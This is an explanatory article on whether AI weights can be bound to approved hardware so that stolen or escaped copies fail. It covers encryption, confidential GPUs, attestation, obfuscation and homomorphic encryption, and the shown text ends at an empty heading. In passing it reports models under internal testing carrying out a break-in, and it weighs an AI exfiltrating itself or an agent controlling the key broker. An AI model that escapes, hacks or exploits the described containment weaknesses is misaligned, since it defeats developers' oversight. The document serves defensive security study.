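# Host dependency as containment: can an AI system be built so that it stops working once it leaves approved infrastructure?

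## What it means for an AI system to depend on its host

Designers can try to make an AI system dependent on its host, meaning that it needs something only its approved host supplies and a copy taken elsewhere does not work. The host is the machines, keys and online services the system runs on, and approved infrastructure is the set of hosts where the developer allows it to run. The idea attracts interest because AI models are easy to copy. An outside thief, a disloyal employee or conceivably the AI system itself could copy a model from the developer's machines to somewhere else, which security specialists call exfiltration, and normally nothing in the copied file would prevent it from running there.

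No developer has publicly reported testing host dependency as a containment barrier on a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The evidence is therefore indirect, and much of it comes from older fields such as chip security and copy protection for films and games.

### Why a copied model normally runs

A present-day AI model is a neural network, in which layers of simple calculating units pass numbers to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that training adjusts the strength of each connection between units, and that these strengths are the model's weights. A large model has billions of weights. Using the model after training is called inference. In a language model, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the input text into short pieces and turns each into numbers. The computer multiplies those numbers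 by the weights, layer after layer, until the last layer produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The computer then picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A language model can run anywhere that has a copy of its files and enough memory and computing power. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to run. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) says the release must include the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. All of that fits on a disk. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 140 gigabytes. Two accelerators (chips for AI calculation, most of them graphics processors, or GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold it with a little room to spare, and a 10-gigabit-per-second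 network link can transfer the file in about two minutes. Frontier models can be much larger, but they also run on the kinds of chips that cloud companies rent out.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model plus surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, that gives the model a memory, a web browser or other tools. Scaffolding is ordinary software, much smaller than the model's weights, and it can run on a different machine from the model. For example, scaffolding on a laptop can send every question to a model in a distant data centre.

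A thief would most want the model's weights, which the research organisation RAND compared in 2024 to the crown jewels of a developer's work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which a thief avoids paying. The thief can also retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. The paper cites research in which this took relatively few training examples and left the model's capabilities intact. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and the same is true of a stolen file that has begun to circulate.

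*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the know-how behind a model, which sits in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are a discrete digital object that a company can keep in one place, which favours the defender. Such an object can be locked to a host, but host dependency does not protect the know-how.

### Encryption, and the moment it has to stop

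Encryption uses a long secret number, called a key, to scramble a file into what looks like random noise. A computer needs the right key to restore the file. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, so two parties can check that they hold the same software by comparing a few dozen characters. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has altered it since.

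Encrypting weights on a disk is easy, and a thief who copies the disk gets only unreadable data. But inference involves multiplying the weights, which ordinarily requires decrypting them first. Cryptographic methods can calculate on encrypted data, but they are much slower. Without them, the host must hold the weights somewhere in readable form, as plaintext weights, and a copy taken from there is as good as the original. Much of the engineering behind host dependency goes into making that place small and hard to reach.

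### How it differs from neighbouring safeguards

Host dependency is a safeguard in case a copy gets out, whereas preventing exfiltration means stopping it from getting out. One security plan can do both. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending against the most capable states, calls for a physical cap on the data that can leave the area where the weights are, to prevent exfiltration. At one megabit per second, for example, the 140-gigabyte file above would need about 13 days to get out. The draft also calls for accelerators that receive data in encrypted form and decrypt it only internally. This is a form of host dependency because it makes the file useless anywhere else.

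A shutdown switch differs from host dependency because it needs someone who notices the problem and still controls the machine. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a US bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers lose that ability when they lose control of the hardware. Grey and Segerie (2025) make this point in *The AI Risk Spectrum* about autonomous replication, by which they mean an AI system copying itself, spreading to other computers and adapting to obstacles without human help. Once copies run elsewhere, the developer can't stop them by switching off its own servers or monitor them through its API (the channel by which outside programs use a hosted model). A host-dependent copy would stop working outside approved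 infrastructure without anyone having to act.

Watermarking is the weakest of these related methods because it doesn't stop a copy from running or make it run less well. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights or output that lets an owner recognise a copy later, which may help in court.

### Four ways to tie a system to its host

Hardware-bound weights work only on a particular chip or type of chip. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes one design that uses a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing flaws identify the individual chip. The weights compute correctly only on the matching chip. A more radical design builds the weights into the transistors, so that the model and the chip are a single object.

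Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated while a computer processes it. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine and from its operator. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* names NVIDIA's H100 as the first GPU with this feature and compares the result to digital rights management, which lets customers play a film but not copy it freely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cautions that most confidential computing is still tied to ordinary central processors, which limits its use for the largest models.

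Remote attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what hardware and software is running, which a distant party can check. It blocks nothing by itself, but it becomes a barrier when a service called a key broker releases the decryption key for the weights only after the check succeeds.

An AI system can depend on its host through a proprietary service, without any special chip. The system relies on something that the developer runs and never releases, most often the model itself, and stops working without it. Every application that uses a closed model through an API already depends on its host in this way, usually for commercial reasons.

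Designers can combine these forms, usually by encrypting the weights, decrypting them in a TEE and using attestation to decide who gets the key.

### What "cannot function" can mean

The claim that a stolen copy "cannot function" can be strong or fairly weak. In the strongest sense, the copy does not run at all, because the program reads noise in place of the weights and produces nothing useful. This happens when the weights are encrypted and the key is missing. Encryption protects the weights completely until someone obtains the key, after which it provides no protection.

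A copy can also run badly or slowly. Hardware-bound weights may load on the wrong chip but produce worse answers, or the thief may have to emulate the missing hardware in software, which slows the model down. The strength of the protection then depends on how much performance is lost. A copy whose accuracy falls to the level of guessing is worthless, but one that loses only a few points keeps most of its capability, and the thief can try to recover the rest by retraining.

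In the weakest form of host dependency, a copy can still run for a time but cannot renew its access. A developer can issue keys or licences that expire, or close the account through which an agent reaches a hosted model. The protection this gives depends on how long access lasts. A week may be plenty for an agent that breaks into networks but far too short for a company that wants to build a product. Expiry also has to be enforced. A chip can stop using an expired key, but nothing enforces expiry on unencrypted weights stored on a thief's own disk.

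### Five cases

Much confusion about host dependency comes from failing to distinguish what leaves the host. This section labels five cases by letter. Host dependency is relevant to the first three, to different degrees, but not to the last two.

(a) *Someone copies the encrypted weights.* Host dependency fits this case best. The file is useless unless the new host also gets the key, so the weights are only as secure as the key and whatever decides who receives it.

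(b) *Someone copies the plaintext weights.* Confidential computing is designed to prevent this, but once the weights have been copied, neither a TEE nor attestation has any effect on the copy. Hardware-bound weights could still help, because they are of little use on other chips. This case is realistic. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scattering weights across an accelerator's memory, starts from the observation that an attacker with physical access can recover plaintext weights from that memory even with confidential computing in place.

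(c) *Only the agent software moves, and it goes on calling the hosted model.* This dependency exists without anyone having designed it. The operator can cut the agent off, provided it can tell the agent's calls from those of ordinary customers. Until then, the agent keeps its full capabilities, and the developer's own computers run the model for it.

(d) *The agent continues on another model.* It needs nothing from its old host, so host dependency cannot stop it, though it may lose some ability in the switch. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about three to six months behind proprietary ones on the most demanding agent benchmarks, which is a small handicap for many purposes. People also switch models in this way. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models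 and datasets, turned to a Chinese model on its own servers when responding to a break-in in July 2026.

The other model may even be an imitation of the protected one. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing model without obtaining its weights. US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based firms had distilled American frontier models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Gekker and colleagues concede that distillation would remain an open problem even if developers kept the weights inside a purpose-built, tamper-resistant device.

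(e) *The system misbehaves without leaving approved infrastructure.* The harm happens even though every key and chip is in order. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) gives the example of a rogue model that undermines safety research or corrupts the training of its successors from inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in also began on approved machines. OpenAI (2026) reported that models being tested internally on those machines had carried it out, and OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the prototype involved.

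### Who might try, and with what access

Security engineers judge a defence by using a threat model, which specifies the attackers and kinds of access the defence should withstand. Four attackers matter for host dependency, and a design that defeats one may do little against another.

An outside thief has to break in. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a 2024 RAND report that Irregular, a security company, helped write. It reports 38 distinct routes of attack and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced states. Thiergart and colleagues describe the most capable attackers as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. A thief who reaches only the storage system gets case (a), while one who gets into the servers during inference may get case (b).

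An insider already has much of what an outside thief would have to obtain, such as passwords, entry to the building and knowledge of how the parts fit together. Some insiders can also add a machine to the approved list, or sign new software for it, without breaking any cryptography. This is why the draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models.

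The owner of the new host has physical access to the machine and as much time as they want to attack it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to protect its contents from the machine's owner, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial chipmakers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The attacker may also be a legitimate host rather than a thief, since developers often run their models in other companies' data centres. *CloakLM* treats anyone with access to that hardware as someone who might extract the weights, even if no copy has ever left approved infrastructure.

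The last potential attacker is the AI system itself, which can access whatever its software can reach: files, network connections, and any passwords it has been given or has found. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, as a distinct form of insider threat, though this version of their draft contains no measures specific to it. A model that moved to a rented server could not open the case and probe the chips without a person's help, so confidential computing's vulnerability to physical attacks should matter less against an AI acting alone than against a state. Insider access is more worrying, because companies increasingly use agents to write and operate their software. An agent that administers the key broker or the list of approved machines would have the same control over where the model can run as the employee it replaced.

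## What theory can and cannot promise

The case for host dependency as containment is an argument with five premises:

1. The weights never exist in plaintext outside protected hardware.
2. Nobody can extract the keys that decrypt them.
3. Nobody can trick the key broker into releasing a key to an unapproved machine.
4. Nobody made a plaintext copy before the protection began.
5. No other available model would serve the copier's purpose nearly as well.

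If all five are true, a copy taken out of approved infrastructure is worth little to its holder. An extracted key, a deceived broker or an old backup would each give that person the model itself. With a good substitute, the barrier would still hold but would matter much less.

### Which premises mathematics supports

The mathematical guarantees are strongest against someone who has the encrypted file but not the key. The only general attack on a good modern cipher is to try the keys one by one. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a computer testing a billion billion per second would need around ten trillion years to test them all. Digital signatures give the key broker similar protection, because nobody without a chip's attestation key can feasibly forge that chip's signature.

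Both guarantees last only as long as the keys stay secret, and keeping them secret is an engineering problem. A key sits in a physical circuit that people designed, manufactured and programmed, and researchers have extracted such keys in the laboratory. The broker can also fail without any forgery, for instance if an insider adds the wrong software to the approved list. Keeping plaintext weights inside protected hardware is also an engineering problem, at least with ordinary encryption.

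The premises about earlier copies and substitute models are factual claims. Training normally produces plaintext weights, and a test copy or backup may survive on a forgotten machine. Whether a substitute exists depends on what other developers release, so this can change from month to month.

Even the mathematical guarantees rest on unproved assumptions. *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that proving no efficient method can break such encryption would also prove P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture about the limits of computation. Cryptographers rely instead on problems that have resisted years of attack, and AI is now used in those attacks. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks the timing is nearly ideal because the world is already replacing its older public-key algorithms. Green hopes that AI will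 test the new ones and increase confidence in them, unless it undermines all the hard problems at once. For host dependency, this is probably a smaller worry than the engineering, because a thief usually has easier options than breaking the cipher.

### Why software alone cannot bind a model to a machine

Suppose a developer uses no special hardware and writes a program that reads the computer's serial number and runs only if it matches the approved machine's. The owner of another machine can edit the program to remove the check, or run it in an emulator (software that imitates a different computer) that supplies the expected number. Hiding a secret key in the program doesn't help, because anyone who copies the program also copies the key. The program gets all its information about its surroundings through a machine that the owner controls.

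Developers have long tried to keep the owner from finding and removing the check by obfuscating the program, which means rewriting it so that it does the same job but nobody can understand the code. The practical record is poor. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2022) report in *Indistinguishability obfuscation* that attackers broke all 97 entries in a 2021 contest for such methods before the contest ended.

The theory starts with a negative result from 2001. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of that work, defines an ideal obfuscator by three conditions. The new program must compute the same function as the old one and be at most polynomially larger and slower. It must also be a "virtual black box", meaning that whatever someone can efficiently work out from the code, they could also have worked out by running the original on inputs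 of their choice and looking at the outputs. For an AI model, this would mean that a thief with the whole file could learn no more than a customer with unlimited access to the API.

Barak and colleagues prove that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof uses two small programs built around two secret random strings, *a* and *b*, each *k* bits long. Program C outputs *b* if its input is *a*, and a row of zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program, runs it on *a*, and outputs 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise.

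Someone who has the code of both programs, however scrambled, can feed C to D and get a 1. If they replace C with a dummy program that always outputs zeros, D almost certainly outputs 0, so they can tell C from the dummy. Someone who can only query the programs has no code for C to give to D, and C looks just like the dummy unless they guess *a*, which has a chance of one in 2^*k* per guess. The code therefore reveals something that queries do not, which breaks the black-box condition. The proof then combines C and D into a single program with a switch between them, so the result also applies to obfuscating one program. Circuits take inputs of a fixed size, which may be too small to hold another circuit's code, so the proof for circuits needs an extra construction that works on encrypted bits.

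This result concerns general-purpose obfuscators, and Barak and colleagues call their own counterexample somewhat contrived. The result does not show that a particular language model's weights are impossible to hide. But under widely believed assumptions, the counterexample also works for very shallow circuits of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Neural networks are therefore not exempt merely because their arithmetic is simple.

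The paper also notes that if someone can reconstruct a function exactly by querying it, then obfuscating it is trivial, because the code reveals nothing they could not learn from queries. This does not strictly apply to substitute models made by distillation, which only approximate the original. But the better the approximation, the less a developer gains by hiding the original.

### What later work on obfuscation achieved

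Barak and colleagues suggested weaker goals that their proof does not rule out, and one of them, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), has become a large research field. Jain and colleagues introduce it with a polynomial written two ways, as (x + y)^16 − (x − y)^16 and as its eight-term expansion. If two programs like these have the same size and compute the same function, an iO scheme produces scrambled versions that no efficient attacker can tell apart. This hides which version the developer started from, but doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. If every program that computes the function reveals the secret, the scrambled one does too.

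The first candidate iO scheme appeared in 2013, and years of attacks and repairs followed. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai built a scheme whose security follows from assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. This settled whether iO is possible, as far as anyone can without resolving P versus NP. But a quantum computer could break the scheme efficiently, and Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the field's main open question is whether a quantum-resistant version exists. The current quantum-resistant candidates rely on new assumptions, many of which have already turned out to be false.

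Efficiency is an even bigger obstacle for AI. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) sped up one step of the process by an estimated factor of at least 2^118, but they still call iO "far from practical" because another step now takes most of the computation. PSE, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, aims in its 2026 roadmap to obfuscate programs that accept at least 64 bits of input, the equivalent of eight characters of text.

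Even perfect, efficient obfuscation would not bind a model to its host. Barak and colleagues point out in a footnote that anyone who has an obfuscated program can reproduce it, so a thief could copy and run the file without understanding it. All ordinary digital information can be copied, and the only known way around this comes from physics, since nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* (2026) describes two proofs that quantum encryption can stop an eavesdropper from splitting a message into two readable copies, but the proofs cover only a single bit, sent once. For a file of billions of weights, the secret that ties the model to its host has to be kept where it won't be copied along with the file.

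### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption lets one party keep the key while the computation happens elsewhere. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, describes a scheme in which a worker without the key can process encrypted data and return an encrypted result without being able to read either. In a toy version, an owner who wants a stranger to add 3 and 5 disguises them as 103 and 205 by adding the secret numbers 100 and 200. The stranger returns 308, and the owner subtracts 300 to get 8. This version can only add, but a fully homomorphic scheme can both add and multiply encrypted data, which is enough to build any computation.

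The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano applied this to containment in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). He imagined a dangerous AI, Hal, that might be able to design a safe one. The operators encrypt Hal and run it homomorphically on a computer that has only the public key, so everything Hal computes or outputs stays encrypted. After a fixed time they destroy Hal. A simple program, the arbiter, then checks under encryption whether Hal's output is the code of an AI that meets a formal test of safety, and the key holder decrypts only the arbiter's one-bit answer, yes or no. If the answer is yes, the operators run the new AI, still encrypted, and the key holder decrypts only its output.

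If nobody can break the encryption, running the encrypted Hal has no effect that an efficient observer could detect. If it had one, the observer could tell an encrypted Hal from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption.

The scheme is attractive for host dependency because the weights would never have to exist in plaintext on the machines that run them. A thief could copy the encrypted model and even run it, but would get only encrypted answers. The model would depend on the key holder, who could keep the key on one small, isolated machine instead of on thousands of accelerators. The scheme does not protect against the use of plaintext copies made before the encryption, and its security depends heavily on one key.

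One reader of Christiano's post argued that people probably won't know how to verify the safety of a finished AI from a hostile source before they know how to build a safe one directly. Another expected a superintelligent AI to corrupt the arbiter. Christiano replied that the arbiter could be simple enough for people to prove how it behaves, and that even a modest one would be useful, such as one that only checks whether a short program correctly predicts some physical data. A third reader worried that a curious key holder might decrypt a rejected answer just to see it. Christiano had also warned in the post that computations that use the key may leak it through stray radiation. The objections about safety tests matter less for host dependency, which only has to keep the model from working elsewhere, but the problems with the key holder and the leaking key apply in full.

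Slowness is the main reason nobody runs large models this way. *FHE can't save us* (2024), another LessWrong post, puts the slowdown from fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times. Recent systems do run real language models, though small ones. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU took 366 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (short pieces of text) with a Meta model that has 8 billion weights. By November 2026, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had cut the time for a prompt of the same length to 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

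These times cover only reading the prompt, and the model would need further passes to write an answer. Without encryption, an H100 can read all 16 gigabytes of this model's weights from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, and processing a prompt this short need not take much longer. The encrypted version is therefore roughly 10,000 times slower, which is within the range given in *FHE can't save us*.

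Both systems also solve an easier problem than Christiano's. They encrypt the user's prompt to protect it from the server, but the server holds the weights in plaintext. Fan and colleagues state that they do not protect the weights. Encrypting the weights too would mean that many multiplications involve two encrypted numbers instead of one, which requires more computation.

*FHE can't save us* concedes that better algorithms and special chips might one day reduce the slowdown to between 10 and 100 times. Its estimates are for encrypting an AI's whole development, including training, whereas host dependency needs only encrypted inference. Even so, a developer facing a tenfold slowdown would need about ten times as many chips to serve the same customers, which few would accept voluntarily. The post also warns that whoever controls the key controls who may use the system. That concern applies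 to any design with a central key broker, even one without homomorphic encryption.

*A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes a faster alternative, secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute together on data that none of them can read. To share a secret number among three parties, the owner picks a random line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each party one point on the line. One point is consistent with every possible secret, but any two determine the line and reveal the number. The parties can add and multiply shared numbers by working on their points and exchanging messages, and they can build any program from those operations.

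The secrecy holds even against unlimited computing power. A demonstration on a simple grid simulation, the Game of Life, ran about three times slower than an unprotected version. A language model would require much more computation, and Fan and colleagues identify the volume of communication between the parties as a main source of overhead in existing systems of this kind. As containment, the method would make the data at any one host useless by itself. It would fail if two of the three hosts pooled their points, or if one thief broke into two of them.

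### One plaintext copy is enough

With ordinary encryption, the defender has to protect the model at every host for as long as the model matters, because a thief who gets one plaintext copy can make any number of others, as happened with cracked films and games. Changing every key and replacing every faulty chip afterwards would not affect those copies. A thief who has only the encrypted file can keep it and wait for someone to find a flaw or leak the key. The developer can re-encrypt its own files under a new key, but the stolen file still opens with the old one. The damage reliably shrinks only as newer models make the stolen one less valuable.

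A calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose *n* hosts hold the model, and each has the same independent chance *p* of leaking a plaintext copy over some period. The chance that none of them leaks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has published a measured *p* for a frontier model.

| Hosts (*n*) | Chance of a leak at each (*p*) | Expected number of leaks (*np*) | Chance of no leak |
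|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

If each host has a one in 10,000 chance of a leak, then a leak somewhere among 10,000 hosts is more likely than not. Running the model on a hundredth as many hosts helps as much as making each host a hundred times safer, and may well be easier. Running for more years raises the risk in the same way as adding hosts. If *p* is the chance of a leak per host per year, the chance of no leak with 100 hosts falls from 99% after one year to 95% after five. With 10,000 hosts, it falls from 37% to less than 1%.

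The formula treats the hosts as independent, which they are not, so it can understate or overstate the chance of no leak. If *p* is still one in 10,000 but the only possible cause of a leak is a flaw that all 10,000 hosts share, then either every host leaks or none does. The chance of no leak is then 99.99%, far better than 37%. At the other extreme, if no two hosts ever leaked in the same period, their separate chances would add up to a certainty that one of them did. With *p* at one in a million, the chance of no leak is at least 99% however the leaks are related, so the remaining uncertainty is whether *p* is really that low.

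Shared flaws are dangerous mainly because they are easy to leave out of an estimate of *p*. Suppose engineers study accidents at individual hosts and estimate a one-in-a-million chance of a leak at each, but the chip design also has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that exposes every host. The chance of no leak drops from 99% to 94%, and no amount of care at individual hosts can raise it above 95%. Hosts also differ. If one neglected machine has a 10% chance of leaking and each of the others has a one-in-a-million chance, the chance of no leak is 89%, and an attacker has good reason to look for that machine.

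The effect reverses when a thief has to break through several defences in turn. One reader of Christiano's post suggested checking the AI's output with two arbiters, each with a 50% chance of having a flaw that the AI could exploit. If the flaws are independent, there is only a 25% chance that the AI can fool both, and perhaps less, because a trick that works on one arbiter might crash the other. Another reader replied that nobody could be confident that the two designs were different enough to justify multiplying the probabilities. If both arbiters share a flaw, the second adds no protection and the chance stays at 50%. The same doubt applies to a trusted execution environment and a key broker if one supplier wrote the software for both, or if one AI agent administers them.

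Realistic values for such calculations have to come from measurement. For key extraction, that means measuring what it costs to get a key out of a current chip and what access it takes. Other values to measure are how often mistakes or insiders lead a broker to approve the wrong machine, how many plaintext copies a developer already has, and how much capability someone loses by switching to another model. The values also depend on who is attacking.

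## How encrypted weights are released only to approved hardware

The most developed design for host dependency restricts access to the decryption key rather than to the encrypted weights. A developer can keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage or give it to a customer. A key broker releases the key only to a machine that proves it has an approved chip and runs approved software. The design is meant to make the first three premises of the containment argument true.

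Most public accounts of such systems come from organisations that design, sell or use them, so they are mainly evidence of what the systems are supposed to do. For example, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a reference design by Pattern Labs, a security company, and Anthropic, an AI developer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, is a more independent account. NVIDIA leaves many details of its GPU confidential computing unpublished, and the researchers worked out some of them by observing the traffic between an H100 GPU and its software.

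### Isolating a virtual machine from its operator

Cloud companies often rent out virtual machines (VMs), each of which behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with other VMs. A program called the hypervisor runs the VMs on a physical machine. It can normally read all of their memory, and so can anyone who controls it, such as an administrator or an intruder.

A confidential VM runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). As Gu and colleagues explain, the processor gives each confidential VM its own temporary encryption key. A circuit in the processor's memory controller encrypts data written to the memory chips and decrypts it when it is read back. The hypervisor can still start and stop the VM, but it can read the VM's memory only in encrypted form. Intel's version of this technology is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV.

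The hardware also disables breakpoints, performance counters and other debugging tools that would let an outsider watch or alter the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that hardware has to enforce these protections because the machine's operator could load system software that bypasses software-only protections.

Designers assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. They do not guarantee that the VM will keep running, since whoever controls the machine can switch it off. This does not weaken containment, because stopping is the safe outcome.

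A confidential VM still has to use untrusted disks and network cards, so it encrypts data before placing it in a staging buffer, an area of shared memory that the devices can access. A disk can store the data encrypted, but a GPU needs the weights in plaintext to multiply them.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches to bringing an accelerator inside the protected area. With native support, the accelerator has its own TEE, which decrypts the weights internally and encrypts the results before they leave. The decryption key can go straight to the accelerator, so the central processor (CPU) only passes along data it cannot read. Alternatively, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator.

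The other approach, bridging, suits accelerators that lack these features. The CPU or the hypervisor reserves the accelerator for the CPU's TEE, for instance by allowing only certain processor cores to reach it. The weights then cross the connection between the two chips unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the result is not airtight. The choice of design determines where the weights are readable during inference:

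| Design | On the CPU | On the connection | In the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, key goes straight to the accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Native, CPU decrypts and re-encrypts | Plaintext inside a TEE | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Bridged | Plaintext inside a TEE | Plaintext | Plaintext |

Sending the key straight to the accelerator exposes the weights least, and it fits the SL5 draft standard's call for accelerators that decrypt data only internally. But according to Gu and colleagues, the H100's confidential mode needs a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor, which holds all the sensitive data before the GPU gets it. A flaw in the CPU's TEE can therefore expose the weights even if the GPU's own protection is perfect. The paper cites 12 studies since 2022 reporting security flaws in AMD's or Intel's technology.

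At start-up, the VM and a control processor on the H100 agree on a shared secret. They derive 44 keys from it, with separate keys for different channels and directions. The VM encrypts data and leaves it in the staging buffer. A circuit on the GPU called a copy engine then decrypts the data into a protected region of GPU memory. The GPU blocks the host machine from reading this region directly. It also gives each transfer a new counter value, so an attacker who records an encrypted message and resends it gets an error.

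Gu and colleagues tested part of this barrier by trying to read the GPU's control registers, about 4.2 million locations, from the host machine. Turning on confidential mode cut the share that returned a non-zero value from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations. NVIDIA does not publish what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether the ones that still returned non-zero values are dangerous, and they asked the company to explain them.

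The protected region has a firewall around it but no encryption. According to an earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), this is because NVIDIA's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip package and probe the connection between the processor and its memory, which the company considers highly impractical. A model's weights therefore sit in plaintext in the accelerator's memory while the model is serving requests. This matters mainly if a well-funded state has the hardware.

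The researchers also examined six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and found that the content of commands was encrypted but much of the accompanying information was not, including the pointers that control the order in which the GPU handles commands. Someone who controls the host machine could see when certain commands ran and might be able to repeat or drop some of them. How long large transfers took also revealed something about their size. None of these leaks exposed weights, and the researchers reported all of them to NVIDIA.

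The weights travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs. CUDA's main parts are closed source, so Gu and colleagues could see it fetch encryption keys but not what it did with them. They inferred how it protects weights from what the threat model would require, and they call their account reasoned speculation. Outsiders therefore have to rely on NVIDIA's assurances about protection on this path, which is the most important one here.

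The tests also used only one GPU at a time, because confidential mode on the researchers' eight-GPU machine did not support more. Large models do not fit on one H100. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the links between accelerators out of their design document, so neither source tests how well the protection works when a model is spread over many chips.

### One key release, step by step

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for releasing model keys. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the standard is for developers whose customers insist on running a model on their own infrastructure. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says that earlier confidential AI protected the customer from the model, whereas the standard "protects the model from the customer".

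The developer first encrypts the weights and prepares a serving program, which will load the model and answer requests. The program must not contain any secrets, because the customer can take it apart. The developer then writes a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them. These include the approved measurements, which are hashes of the software that may receive the key. Both the developer and a custodian, who runs the key broker, sign the manifest. A release then goes as follows:

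1. The serving program asks the broker for the key. The broker replies with a challenge, a fresh value that it will accept only once, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.
2. The hardware measures the software by computing hashes of what it has loaded.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of transport keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
4. The chip produces an attestation that covers the challenge, the measurement and the public transport key, and signs it with its attestation key. If the manifest requires an approved GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
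5. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates that link them to the chipmakers, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the challenge is fresh. It compares the measurement with the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker seals the model key, which means encrypting it with the public transport key. Only the program that holds the private transport key can open it.

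The program can now decrypt the weights inside the TEE and pass them to the GPU. Sealing the key is meant to stop relay attacks, in which someone forwards a genuine attestation from another machine to try to get the key. The attacker would receive a sealed key that they could not open.

According to Gu and colleagues, a verifier inside the confidential VM checks an H100's identity by collecting a chain of five certificates, each used to verify the one below it. The lowest belongs to the key that signs the GPU's attestation, which derives from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. The highest is NVIDIA's own root certificate. The driver supplies a copy of this root, but the verifier replaces it with one it already trusts, in case someone has tampered with the driver. The verifier then checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid.

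The GPU's attestation contains 64 records, with hashes of components such as firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference values that NVIDIA signs and publishes. Secure boot stops the GPU from running firmware that NVIDIA never signed, but it does not stop someone from installing an old signed version with a known flaw, so the comparison is still necessary.

A developer who relies on this process must trust NVIDIA to keep its signing keys secret, publish correct reference values and revoke compromised chips promptly. Trusting NVIDIA and the custodian is probably better than trusting the customer, but a mistake by NVIDIA would affect every customer at once, like the shared flaws in the leak calculations above.

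### How one changed measurement leads to a refusal

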